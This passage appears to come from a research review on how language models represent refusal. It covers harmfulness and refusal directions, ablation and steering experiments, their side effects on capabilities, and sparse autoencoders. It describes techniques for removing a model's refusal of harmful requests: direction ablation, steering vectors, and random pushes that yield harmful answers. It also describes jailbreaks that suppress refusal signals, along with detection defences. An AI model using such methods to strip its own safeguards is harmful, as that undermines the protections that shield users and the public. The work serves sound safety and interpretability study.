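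In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions. By itself, this is weak evidence that the directions encode different properties, because a model could represent one property along different directions at different tokens. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives another reason for caution, as it traced a similarly low cosine largely to harmless prompts that a model refused because of alarming keywords. The separation may also depend on depth, since *HARC* (2026) finds the two directions furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

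Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed an inversion task. They told the model what a user wanted to do and asked whether this could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges a request harmful usually replies with words of refusal, but in this task the same judgement requires a word of agreement.

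Their slides give one harmless and one harmful example:

| What the user wants | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake request changes the answer to "Certainly". If that direction only promoted words of refusal, the answer would have stayed "No". Adding the refusal direction to the cake request leaves the answer at "No", which is less informative because an edit that did nothing would have the same result. On the bomb request, though, adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a stronger judgement of harm would produce.

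The task therefore shows that the two directions are not interchangeable, and that adding the refusal direction does not work simply by making requests seem more harmful. It does not show that the refusal direction encodes a decision to decline. "No" is a direct answer to the question, so the direction may instead promote negative wording that usually amounts to a refusal.

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals can be used to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, suppress the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal intact. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by the harmfulness cluster its activation falls into. Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3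 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely unchanged in models further trained to accept harmful instructions.

The moral representation and the refusal direction also seem to develop at different stages of training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes copies of the model from throughout its training. He built a three-dimensional "moral subspace" from the differences between moral and neutral texts in three datasets. One thousand steps into pretraining, when a model learns from general text, the moral representation already had a cosine of 0.87 with its form at the end of pretraining. The refusal direction of the finished chat model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction computed from the same kind of prompts before chat training. That is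 above chance but small, so most of the refusal direction comes from chat training.

The model's representation of harm seems to come partly from pretraining. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that harmfulness directions found late in pretraining can steer the finished chat model, though less effectively than those found after chat training.

Reblitz-Richardson next asked which information refusal depends on. He took 42 pairs of matched requests, copied part of the activation from one request to its partner, and measured how far the model's response followed. As he copied more of the moral subspace, the model's moral judgements followed more closely. Refusal did not change any further once he had copied a single harm direction, and about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral subspace. When he ablated the refusal direction, OLMo-3 stopped refusing,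 but its score on moral judgement was almost the same (0.73 against 0.75).

These results suggest that the model first represents harm, and later layers use that representation to decide whether to refuse. This would explain why steering along the harmfulness direction causes refusals, while steering along the refusal direction does not make the model judge a cake to be harmful. The influence of other factors on the decision probably varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B did draw on broader moral content.

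### Refusing and knowing

Llama-3.1-8B represents refusal separately from what it has learned about hazardous subjects. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested this with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged, but made the model less likely to refuse open-ended versions of the questions.

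The multiple-choice half of this test is weaker than it looks. When Llama has to answer with a letter, its activations have a cosine of only about 0.035 with the refusal direction, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. The cosine reaches 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended versions of the questions it mostly refuses. Ablation therefore had little to remove in the multiple-choice format, and a small effect was likely in any case.

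The unedited model's behaviour is better evidence. Epifantsev and colleagues asked Llama each open-ended question ten times and grouped the questions by how often it refused. When the same questions were multiple-choice, Llama was about as accurate on those it had usually refused as on those it had never refused. Refusal training had hidden the hazardous knowledge only when the questions were open-ended.

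### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues chose one vector per model, which does not show that only one would have worked. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to look for whole regions of refusal directions. They searched for N perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

causes refusal when added and removes it when ablated. Such a region is a cone. Negative values are excluded because they would push against refusal.

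They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check each cone, they ablated 256 randomly sampled directions from it, one at a time. As they added dimensions to the cone, ablation more often failed to stop the model from refusing, but this happened more slowly in larger models. They suggest that a wider residual stream has room for more distinct refusal directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the smallest model.

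A single refusal mechanism can produce a cone. Suppose a later layer adds the activation's components along two perpendicular directions and triggers a refusal if the total exceeds 3. A harmful prompt has the activation (2, 2), with a total of 4. Ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), and ablating (0, 1) leaves (2, 0), each with a total of 2. Ablating (0.6, 0.8), which lies between them, leaves (0.32, −0.24), with a total of 0.08. Ablating any direction between the two axes stops the refusal, and adding enough of any of them to a harmless prompt's activation triggers one. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though the later layer uses only the total.

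Representational independence, the test described earlier, is stricter than orthogonality because ablating either direction must leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Wollschläger and colleagues penalized such changes in their search for refusal directions, and found several that were nearly independent of one another and of the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together weakened refusal further. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not have this effect, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of refusal.

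The evidence for separate mechanisms still has limits. Wollschläger and colleagues fitted every direction to the same target replies, which they had produced by steering with the difference-in-means direction. Each additional independent direction was also less effective. The objection to Hewitt's vectors applies here too, since an optimiser can find vectors that affect a model but that the model does not normally use. The researchers partly address this objection by showing that changing a prompt's text can lower the activation along one of their independent directions.

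### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline harmless requests, such as processing a recording when they can't handle audio, or translating a text the user forgot to include. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of prompts. Six covered safety and content policy, including hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two covered requests that were beyond the model's abilities or treated it as human, and two covered incomplete or unanswerable requests. The last came from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal.

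For each set, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average activation on 32 benign prompts from the average on 32 prompts that call for a refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the resulting directions varied widely. About a third of the pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6, and nearly half were above 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest. When they recomputed a direction from other prompts of the same kind, the average cosine between versions was at least 0.95, so small samples do not explain these differences.

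Ten of the 11 directions draw their benign prompts from the same pool, which can produce a cosine near 0.5 even without a common refusal feature. If the average activations for two kinds of refusal and for the benign prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two refusal directions are the sides that meet at the benign corner, so they are 60 degrees apart and their cosine is exactly 0.5. The high cosines among the safety sets are better evidence of something shared, as is the cosine of 0.63 between the general safety set and XSTest, which used its own benign prompts.

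Steering had much the same effect along all 11 directions. Adding enough of any one made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of benign ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for how readily the model refuses. Some of the similarity arises because refusal rates were near their maximum. At a lower strength, the crime direction made Gemma refuse every benign prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%.

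Ablation produced much larger differences. When the researchers ablated a safety direction, Gemma no longer refused any requests in the hate speech and crime sets, but it still refused 34% to 45% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities, or that treated it as human. Arditi and colleagues' finding that ablating such a direction stops refusal therefore holds for harmful requests, but not for every kind of refusal.

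Geometry explains part of the contrast, since a partial overlap between two directions has more effect when adding a direction than when ablating it. A researcher can also make up for a partial overlap by adding more of the direction, but cannot ablate a direction more strongly. Directions that overlap only partly can therefore look interchangeable when added and distinct when ablated.

### Different wording for the same refusal

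The separate directions affect how a model refuses more clearly than whether it refuses. Joad and colleagues added each direction while Gemma responded to harmful prompts that it would have refused anyway. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the prompt as unclear in 76% of refusals. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it did not understand. The safety directions mostly produced refusals on ethical or legal grounds. The pattern was less consistent in Llama and Qwen.

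In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to reveal the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the model. For each kind of refusal, they fitted a linear classifier to separate it from ordinary questions, and used the direction along which the classifier separated them. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. The harmful-request direction had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the usual difference-in-means direction, and the system-prompt direction had one of 0.24. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the usual direction is a mixture of category-specific parts.

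They then added the difference-in-means direction for harmful requests while the model responded to questions about its system prompt. The model still refused more than 80% of these questions, but words and phrases about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was about 1 to 2. For example, when a user asked for its safety guidelines, the unedited model introduced itself as an AI assistant, while the edited model said that it would not help with illegal or harmful activities. In the reverse experiment, the direction for questions about the system prompt changed the wording of refusals to harmful requests much less.

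With only ten prompts per category and 3,584 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, so the exact angle of 75 degrees is weak evidence. Khindkar and Povarova got better evidence from the model's replies when they suppressed SAE latents associated with each category. Suppressing the latents for harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals about the system prompt at 100%. Suppressing the latents for system prompt requests cut refusals about the system prompt to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%, although many of the lost refusals became evasive replies rather than answers.

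### One feature, several, or an average?

The simplest interpretation is that the direction represents one feature, an intention to refuse. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* supports this with an experiment. Adding a fixed amount of the direction affects prompts differently because some start with a larger component along it. The experiment instead set this component to the same value on every prompt, measured relative to its average on harmless prompts. In Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless prompts then led to refusal at similar rates, so this one number determines most of the decision on such prompts. However, a direction that combines several features could produce the same result if later layers respond to their sum.

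Comparing equally harmful prompts gives a sharper test. Joad and colleagues computed a direction from benign prompts alone, subtracting Gemma's average activation on the prompts it answered from its average on those it refused. If the usual refusal direction represented only refusal, the two directions should have been nearly the same. Their cosine similarity was about 0.10, and 0.39 on XSTest prompts, both far from the value of 1 for identical directions. Most of the usual direction must therefore reflect something about refused harmful prompts that refused benign prompts lack.

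This result is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, at the end of the template, refused harmless prompts lie near refused harmful ones. The two studies used different models and prompts, and running both tests on the same ones would show whether the results really conflict. Even so, the inversion task and the refusals that remain after ablation of a safety direction are both evidence against a single feature that covers harm and every kind of refusal.

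The direction controls refusal much better than random directions do, and it hardly changes when researchers recompute it from new prompts of the same kind. An artefact of averaging that the model itself does not use would not explain either result. But the choice of prompts has large effects. Joad and colleagues built two safety directions for Gemma from the same benchmark but selected the prompts differently. Across all 11 kinds of refusal, ablating one direction removed 2% of the model's refusals, and ablating the other removed 76%. A single difference-in-means vector is therefore an unreliable guide to how a model represents refusal.

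The findings fit best with several features, for harm and for other reasons to decline, feeding into a common component that makes the model refuse. This explains why many directions can cause refusal, why ablation transfers poorly between categories, and why the wording of refusals differs between directions. The nature of the common component is less clear. Joad and colleagues point to a shared core of SAE latents. For each set of prompts, they listed the 1,000 latents that best distinguished refused from answered prompts, and in the middle layer they studied, 893 latents appeared in all 11 lists. But Khindkar and Povarova report that only about 91 latents are active at a time in their autoencoder for the same layer of the same model, so many of the 893 may barely distinguish refused from answered prompts.

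The shared part could be a separate feature, or just the point where later layers add up different reasons to refuse. Either way, a difference in means also includes whatever else distinguished the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Ablating that direction can therefore damage benign features of the harmful prompts' topics and wording, even if the model represents refusal separately from them.

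## What else changes when a direction is removed or added?

Researchers test a model on harmless tasks after editing its refusal direction to find out how much the edit changes besides refusal. If the model scores lower, the edit has made it worse at those tasks, but the lower score doesn't explain why. The harmful behaviour and the useful ability may share a feature, or the edit may be crude enough to disturb almost anything the model does.

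### Removing refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction in ordinary chat models barely changed their scores on most general benchmarks. The clearest exception was TruthfulQA, where Wollschläger and colleagues also measured a drop. That drop may overstate the loss of ability, because many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories or stereotypes. A good answer to these has to challenge the question, and a model that no longer refuses may also do that less often.

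Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, seem to lose more accuracy. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated a refusal direction in four open reasoning models and tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a mixed set of hard reasoning problems. Ten of the twelve scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. The mathematics test has only 30 questions, so its individual scores are imprecise, but the overall pattern is clear.

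Some edited models also failed to finish their chains of thought. On a set of harmful prompts, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B left 2.4% of its outputs unfinished before editing and 39.9% after one version of the edit. Some chains fell into endless loops or turned into gibberish. The benchmark scores come from a different version, which left only 4.1% unfinished, so breakdowns on that scale probably do not explain the drop in scores.

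A long chain of thought gives small errors more chances to matter. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves the whole problem 82% of the time. If an edit lowers the reliability of each step to 98%, the model solves the problem only 67% of the time, a relative loss of 18%. The same edit would hardly change the model's score on a test with one-step answers.

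The direction may also have captured more than refusal. For the benchmark tests, Yamaguchi and colleagues computed it as the average activation in chains of thought from refused prompts minus the average in chains from answered prompts. Presumably, the model works on the task in chains that lead to an answer and discusses rules and risks in chains that lead to a refusal. The difference would then include some of what the model uses to solve problems, so ablating the direction would hurt mathematical performance even if the model represents refusal separately from problem-solving.

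Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models than in chat models. The measurements fit this conclusion but don't show whether refusal and reasoning share a feature.

### Cutting in fewer places

Ablating a direction from the residual stream removes part of every earlier block's contributions, including those of blocks unrelated to refusal. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) investigated how many of these contributions they needed to change.

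They studied four open models with roughly 2 to 24 billion parameters. They ablated the refusal direction from the outputs of individual blocks instead of from the residual stream, and repeatedly left out whichever block mattered least. Ablating it from only 28% to 48% of the blocks kept 88% to 101% of the usual edit's effect on refusal; in one model, the smaller set worked slightly better than the usual edit. When they ablated the direction only from the blocks they had left out, the models from Google and Microsoft still refused almost everything. Mistral Small 3.2 and especially Qwen3-4B refused somewhat less, so their refusal signal is more spread out.

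Siu and colleagues also tried keeping only the direction's largest entries, enough to make up 95% of its squared length. This took 51% to 54% of the entries and preserved 86% to 99% of the effect. They take this as a sign that refusal lines up with particular entries of the residual stream, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The entries of a random direction roughly follow a normal distribution, so the largest 55% of them would make up the same share of its squared length. The trimmed direction is also nearly the same as the original, with a cosine of about 0.97.

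The capability tests compare the narrow cut, with both restrictions, with ablation from all the earlier blocks. MMLU is a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems with written solutions. The table shows the change in percentage points from the unedited model:

| Model | MMLU, all blocks | MMLU, narrow cut | GSM8K, all blocks | GSM8K, narrow cut |
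|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −3.0 |
| Phi-4-Mini | −22.4 | −2.0 | −28.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.7 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

A third test measured how well the models predict ordinary text, and the narrow cut did less damage in all four models. Across all three tests, it did no more damage than the broad cut in ten of the twelve comparisons. Most of the differences are small, though. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 46%, like Gemma's, has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Phi-4-Mini's result matters most, because the narrow cut avoided more than 90% of the loss on both benchmarks and still kept 93% of the effect on refusal.

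Almost all of Phi-4-Mini's loss therefore came from removing the direction too broadly, not from removing anything that refusal needs. It is less clear what the broad removal destroyed. Some blocks may use the same direction for an unrelated purpose, in which case the direction was shared but the two signals came from different blocks. Or those blocks may add a constant amount along the direction on every prompt, and later blocks may malfunction when that amount drops to zero. In both cases, a developer can avoid most of the damage by choosing where to remove the direction.

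The narrow cut lowered scores by at most 3 points on any benchmark, so a feature that both refusal and these abilities need can account for a loss of at most 3 points. The same approach is worth trying on the reasoning models, where it might also reduce the larger losses.

### Nine kinds of behaviour

Knowledge and mathematics are only part of what an edit can disturb. A team with the same lead author, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark that measures nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets. The areas are:

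- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a group
- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes to answer a question
- intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the text the model was given
- extrinsic hallucination, which makes claims that neither that text nor the training data supports
- social behaviours, including sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user), claims to human traits, favouring certain brands and trying to prolong the conversation
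- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and subtly changing a user's opinion when asked to rephrase it
- normative judgement, which covers everyday moral dilemmas and political statements

The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards five goals: removing refusal, and reducing each kind of bias and each kind of hallucination. They included refusal removal because it shows how robust a model's safeguards are. For each goal, they compared five methods. Two ablate a difference-in-means direction, one by setting the activation's component along it to zero and the other by setting that component to its average on the contrasting prompts. The other three add a direction, which one method takes from pairs of multiple-choice answers and two take from the main axis along which activations, or differences between them, vary.

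Let y be a model's score on a dataset before steering and y′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The two main measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²)

The effectiveness average covers the datasets for the steered behaviour, and the entanglement average covers the datasets for all other behaviours. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. If a score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the effectiveness is 0.5. For refusal, the score is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, so high effectiveness means steering largely removed the safeguard.

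Entanglement measures the typical size of a side effect. If steering changes the scores on four other datasets by +0.02, −0.02, 0 and −0.20, the entanglement is about 0.10, almost entirely because of the last dataset. Because the formula squares the changes, an improvement counts as much as a loss, and random variation between runs also raises the result. A high value therefore means that other behaviour changed, but not necessarily for the worse.

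Refusal was the easiest behaviour to steer. The two ablation methods achieved more than half of the possible change in Llama and Qwen, whereas even successful steering against bias achieved less than 20%. Removing refusal also had the widest side effects. It substantially changed every other area except graduate-level science questions, and its most consistent effects were to make models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. Scores for everyday morality fell by up to 26%. Morality and explicit bias got much worse in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen, so removing refusal does not necessarily make a model more immoral or toxic.

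Across all the experiments, social behaviours were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. Steering against intrinsic hallucination reduced hallucination in both Gemma and Llama, but it also changed their political answers. Gemma agreed with left-leaning statements more often and Llama with right-leaning ones, with shifts ranging from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. If both models avoided hallucination through a feature that carried the same political content, their answers should have shifted in the same direction.

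Some of these side effects may be changes in refusal. When a lonely user asks a model for friendship and it explains that it is a program, it is declining a request, and Joad and colleagues found that Gemma has a refusal direction for requests that treat it as human. Removing refusal could therefore worsen a score for social behaviour without changing any separate social feature. This explanation works less well for moral dilemmas, because the model only has to pick an answer.

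The side effects also depend on the steering method. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against extrinsic hallucination, one method also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while another increased it. The model and its features were the same in both cases, so at least part of the difference must come from how each method estimates or applies its direction. The researchers normally rejected any edit that changed the model's predictions on everyday prompts too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target kind reduced the side effects but did not remove them.

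Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause, with many safety-related concepts packed into too few dimensions, but they call this a hypothesis that their experiments do not test. Random crowding alone would not explain the side effects of removing refusal well, because chance overlaps are too small for a single ablation to do visible damage. For the hypothesis to hold, models would have to place related concepts unusually close together, as the toy networks did with features that occurred in the same inputs.

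### Amplifying refusal, and philosophy

Adding a direction can do more damage than removing one, because the researcher sets the amount. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more reliably. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, looked for latents that were active while it refused an unsafe request, and chose the one that raised refusal most. They then held that latent at a fixed high strength:

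x′ = x + (c − f)d

Here d is the latent's direction, f is its normal strength on the token and c is the strength the researchers chose. On a mathematics problem, where a refusal latent should have a strength of zero, the edit adds the full c units of d to the activation. The results for two values of c were:

| | No steering | Moderate strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
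| Safe prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| MMLU accuracy | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65% | 60% | 54% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 83% | 70% | 36% |

The extra refusals of safe prompts would be expected from a stronger push towards refusal. The lower benchmark scores are more surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question. It answered more of them incorrectly, even in harmless subjects such as mathematics. In a smaller experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K accuracy similarly fell from 79% to 61%.

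O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with a latent for Western philosophy to check whether the drop in benchmark scores was specific to refusal. Amplifying this latent made the model bring up philosophers whatever the question, and in one answer the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying the latent also lowered the benchmark scores, sometimes by more than the refusal latent had. The drop from the refusal latent is therefore not enough to show that refusal shares features with general ability.

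Philosophy has no obvious connection with safety, so if refusal were unusually entangled with ability, amplifying the philosophy latent should have reduced ability less than amplifying the refusal latent did. The losses are therefore better explained by the method, which forces a strong signal into every token whether or not it is relevant. However, a single control latent is weak evidence, especially since it was also active during the refusal in which the researchers found the refusal latent. A stronger test would compare refusal with many latents and with directions that have no meaning.

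### Steering towards harmless goals

A developer may want to steer a model for reasons unrelated to harm. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used benign data to make two steering vectors, one that made models more willing to answer and one that made them write in JSON, a format that other software can read. Both vectors worked. In Gemma 7B, for example, the refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of JSON answers that were valid rose from 69% to 81%.

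Both vectors also weakened refusal of harmful requests in all three models tested. With the willingness vector, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 38.5% of harmful requests, up from 2%. With the JSON vector, Llama 2 7B went from 0% to 11.5%. The JSON result is harder to explain than the willingness result, because the willingness vector comes from the contrast between refusing and complying, and pushes against refusal on every prompt.

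Xiong and colleagues found that steering changes the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of a reply. Chat models usually begin a refusal with a stock phrase, and a reply that has to open with a JSON bracket cannot begin that way. Once the model has started an answer, it tends to continue it. This would put JSON formatting and refusal in conflict at the start of the reply, even if they don't share a direction.

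They also argue that steering makes harmful prompts look harmless inside the model. In a two-dimensional map of the activations at one late layer, 61% of the harmful prompts crossed into the harmless region with the willingness vector, and 58% with the JSON vector. Such maps distort distances, so the percentages are weak evidence. Their similarity is also puzzling, because the willingness vector increased harmful answers more than the JSON vector did.

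Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether overlap with the refusal direction predicts such side effects. They steered six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. For each vector, they measured its cosine similarity with the refusal direction and how much it changed the share of harmful requests the model answered, using prompts that included a simple jailbreak. Cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in that change in five models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B.

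Even a small overlap with the refusal direction can change a model's behavior. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the fitted line implies that a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to that direction raises the share of harmful answers by about 19 percentage points more, per unit of steering strength, than a vector at right angles to it. The effect of a given cosine grew with model size among the three larger Qwen models. But for everyday concepts, Kozlowski and Boutyline found weaker spillovers in the larger of their two models, so a developer cannot count on size to reduce side effects.

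Li and colleagues then removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it. This shrank the change in refusal by only about 15% to 25% in most models, whereas it should have eliminated the change if the overlap were the only cause. The overlap therefore accounts for only a small part of the side effect in most models, even though the cosine predicts it.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The vectors may also overlap with other refusal directions, such as those Wollschläger and colleagues found, or later layers may rebuild the component the researchers removed. In either case, a single cosine similarity would not capture all the ways the vectors interact with refusal. The correction removes only the direct overlap, so a developer who makes a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction still has to test whether the steered model refuses.

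### Random directions

A random direction doesn't represent anything, so its side effects show how much damage comes from steering itself. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered several models along random directions and gave them 100 harmful requests that all the models normally refuse. The share of harmful answers rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the kind of request. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over 1,000 random directions was 4.6%.

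The researchers then steered the same model along 1,000 sparse autoencoder latents, and it again gave harmful answers to an average of 4.6% of requests. The latents most effective at producing harmful answers stood for harmless things such as brand identity or verbs that express possibility. Of the 1,000 latents, 817 produced a harmful answer to at least one request. Most latents would be expected to do so, given an average of 4.6 harmful answers per 100 requests. No latent produced harmful answers to more than 35 requests.

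Korznikov and colleagues steered along latents at a later layer than random directions, and random pushes have less effect at that later layer, so the equal averages do not quite show that the two are equally disruptive. In a separate comparison at the same layer and strength, using a single harmful request, steering along latents produced 1 to 4 percentage points more harmful answers than steering along random directions. Benign concepts may therefore overlap slightly with whatever supports refusal, but most of the effect does not require this overlap.

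Geometry also makes direct overlap with the refusal direction an unlikely explanation. In Llama, a random push as long as the activation itself would usually change the refusal component by only 1.6% of the activation's length, because random directions barely overlap. That is about a fifth of the gap that Epifantsev and colleagues found between benign prompts and questions that the same model mostly refused, and half of all random pushes would increase the refusal component. Korznikov and colleagues found that the latents that caused harmful answers had cosines near zero with a known refusal direction.

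Adding a steering vector can weaken refusal even if the vector doesn't point against the refusal direction. Llama rescales activations to a standard size before each block processes them. If the vector is as long as the activation and at right angles to it, their sum is √2 times as long, so rescaling shrinks the original activation by 29%. This weakens the refusal signal, and the model may then answer requests that it would otherwise have narrowly refused. The large variation between subjects is consistent with this explanation, as random steering made Llama answer 13% of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those for sexual content. This mechanism could explain such results without a shared feature, though the arithmetic does not prove that it causes them.

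In the earlier experiments, the rise to 38.5% with the vector for willingness was far larger than random vectors usually cause. The 11.5% for the JSON vector is within the range that Korznikov and colleagues found for meaningless directions, although the models, requests and strengths differed. To show that JSON itself is related to refusal, researchers would need to compare its vector with random vectors of the same size in the same model. The effect of alarming words on refusal, described earlier, passed such a test.

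A random direction is a much weaker control for ablation. Ablating one removes so little of the activation that it will look harmless almost regardless of how the model works, while ablating a difference-in-means direction may remove far more. A fair comparison would use other directions along which activations vary by a similar amount, so that both edits remove about as much.

### What multiple-choice tests can miss

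At the steering strength that produced harmful answers to 4.6% of requests, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the edit was safe. Siu, Crispino and colleagues also found that steering barely harmed reasoning, with entanglement below 2%, but their main reasoning tests were multiple-choice. Yamaguchi and colleagues found much larger losses on harder problems that require long chains of thought, though in different models.

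A multiple-choice question can hide damage from an edit because the model only has to rank the correct letter above the others. If the edit lowers the probability of the right letter from 90% to 60%, a model that picks the likeliest letter still gets full marks. In a written solution, one wrong number can make every later line wrong. The multiple-choice format can also leave the edit little to change, as it did when Epifantsev and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in a multiple-choice test.

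The choice of test can change which edit appears gentler. In the component study, the narrow cut lowered Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score by 0.6 points, while the broad cut lowered it by 1.5. On the written problems of GSM8K, the narrow cut lowered the score by 3.0 points and the broad cut by 1.6, though this difference is close to the margin of error.

Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate a loss of knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified the refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini, the model chose C far more often than any other answer. A model with a strong bias toward one letter will fail many questions it could otherwise answer correctly. But the written mathematics scores fell just as far, so the damage went beyond a bias toward C.

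## Do sparse autoencoders separate harmful features from benign ones?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer an alternative to difference-in-means directions, which mix harmful features with whatever else differs between two sets of prompts. An SAE learns directions that recur in a model's activations without using labels, and researchers then identify which latents relate to harm. If harmful and benign features have separate latents, a developer could suppress the harmful ones without suppressing the benign ones.

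### How an autoencoder builds its dictionary

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the encoding of an activation x and its reconstruction x̂ as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), then x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is the list of latent strengths, σ is a function such as ReLU, each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the b terms are constants. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

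‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent strengths multiplied by λ, which sets the weight given to sparsity. Some newer designs penalise the number of active latents instead of their total strength.

The sparsity penalty lets a dictionary separate features that a single direction mixes. Suppose a dictionary for a two-dimensional space has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). Two units of the third latent reconstruct it exactly, but so do 1.2 units of the first plus 1.6 units of the second. The total strength is 2 with the third latent alone and 2.8 with the other two, so training favours using the third alone. Projecting the activation onto (1, 0) would have given 1.2 and suggested that the first feature was present. The penalty separates features this way only if the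 model's features are sparse and the dictionary contains the right directions.

### Splitting and absorption

In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 latents, one latent fired on all base64 text, which encodes computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three latents covered the same text. One fired more on letters, another fired more on digits, and the third fired on base64 that contained readable writing, a pattern the researchers found only by decoding the text. With 16,384 latents, many more covered base64. This replacement of a broad latent by several narrower ones as the dictionary grows is called feature splitting.

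A sparse autoencoder may split dangerous biology across many latents, so a safety team that finds one may have missed the others. Suppressing that latent would leave the rest active, and the team might not guess how the topic was split. A smaller dictionary reduces this problem, but its broader latents are more likely to cover harmless biology too.

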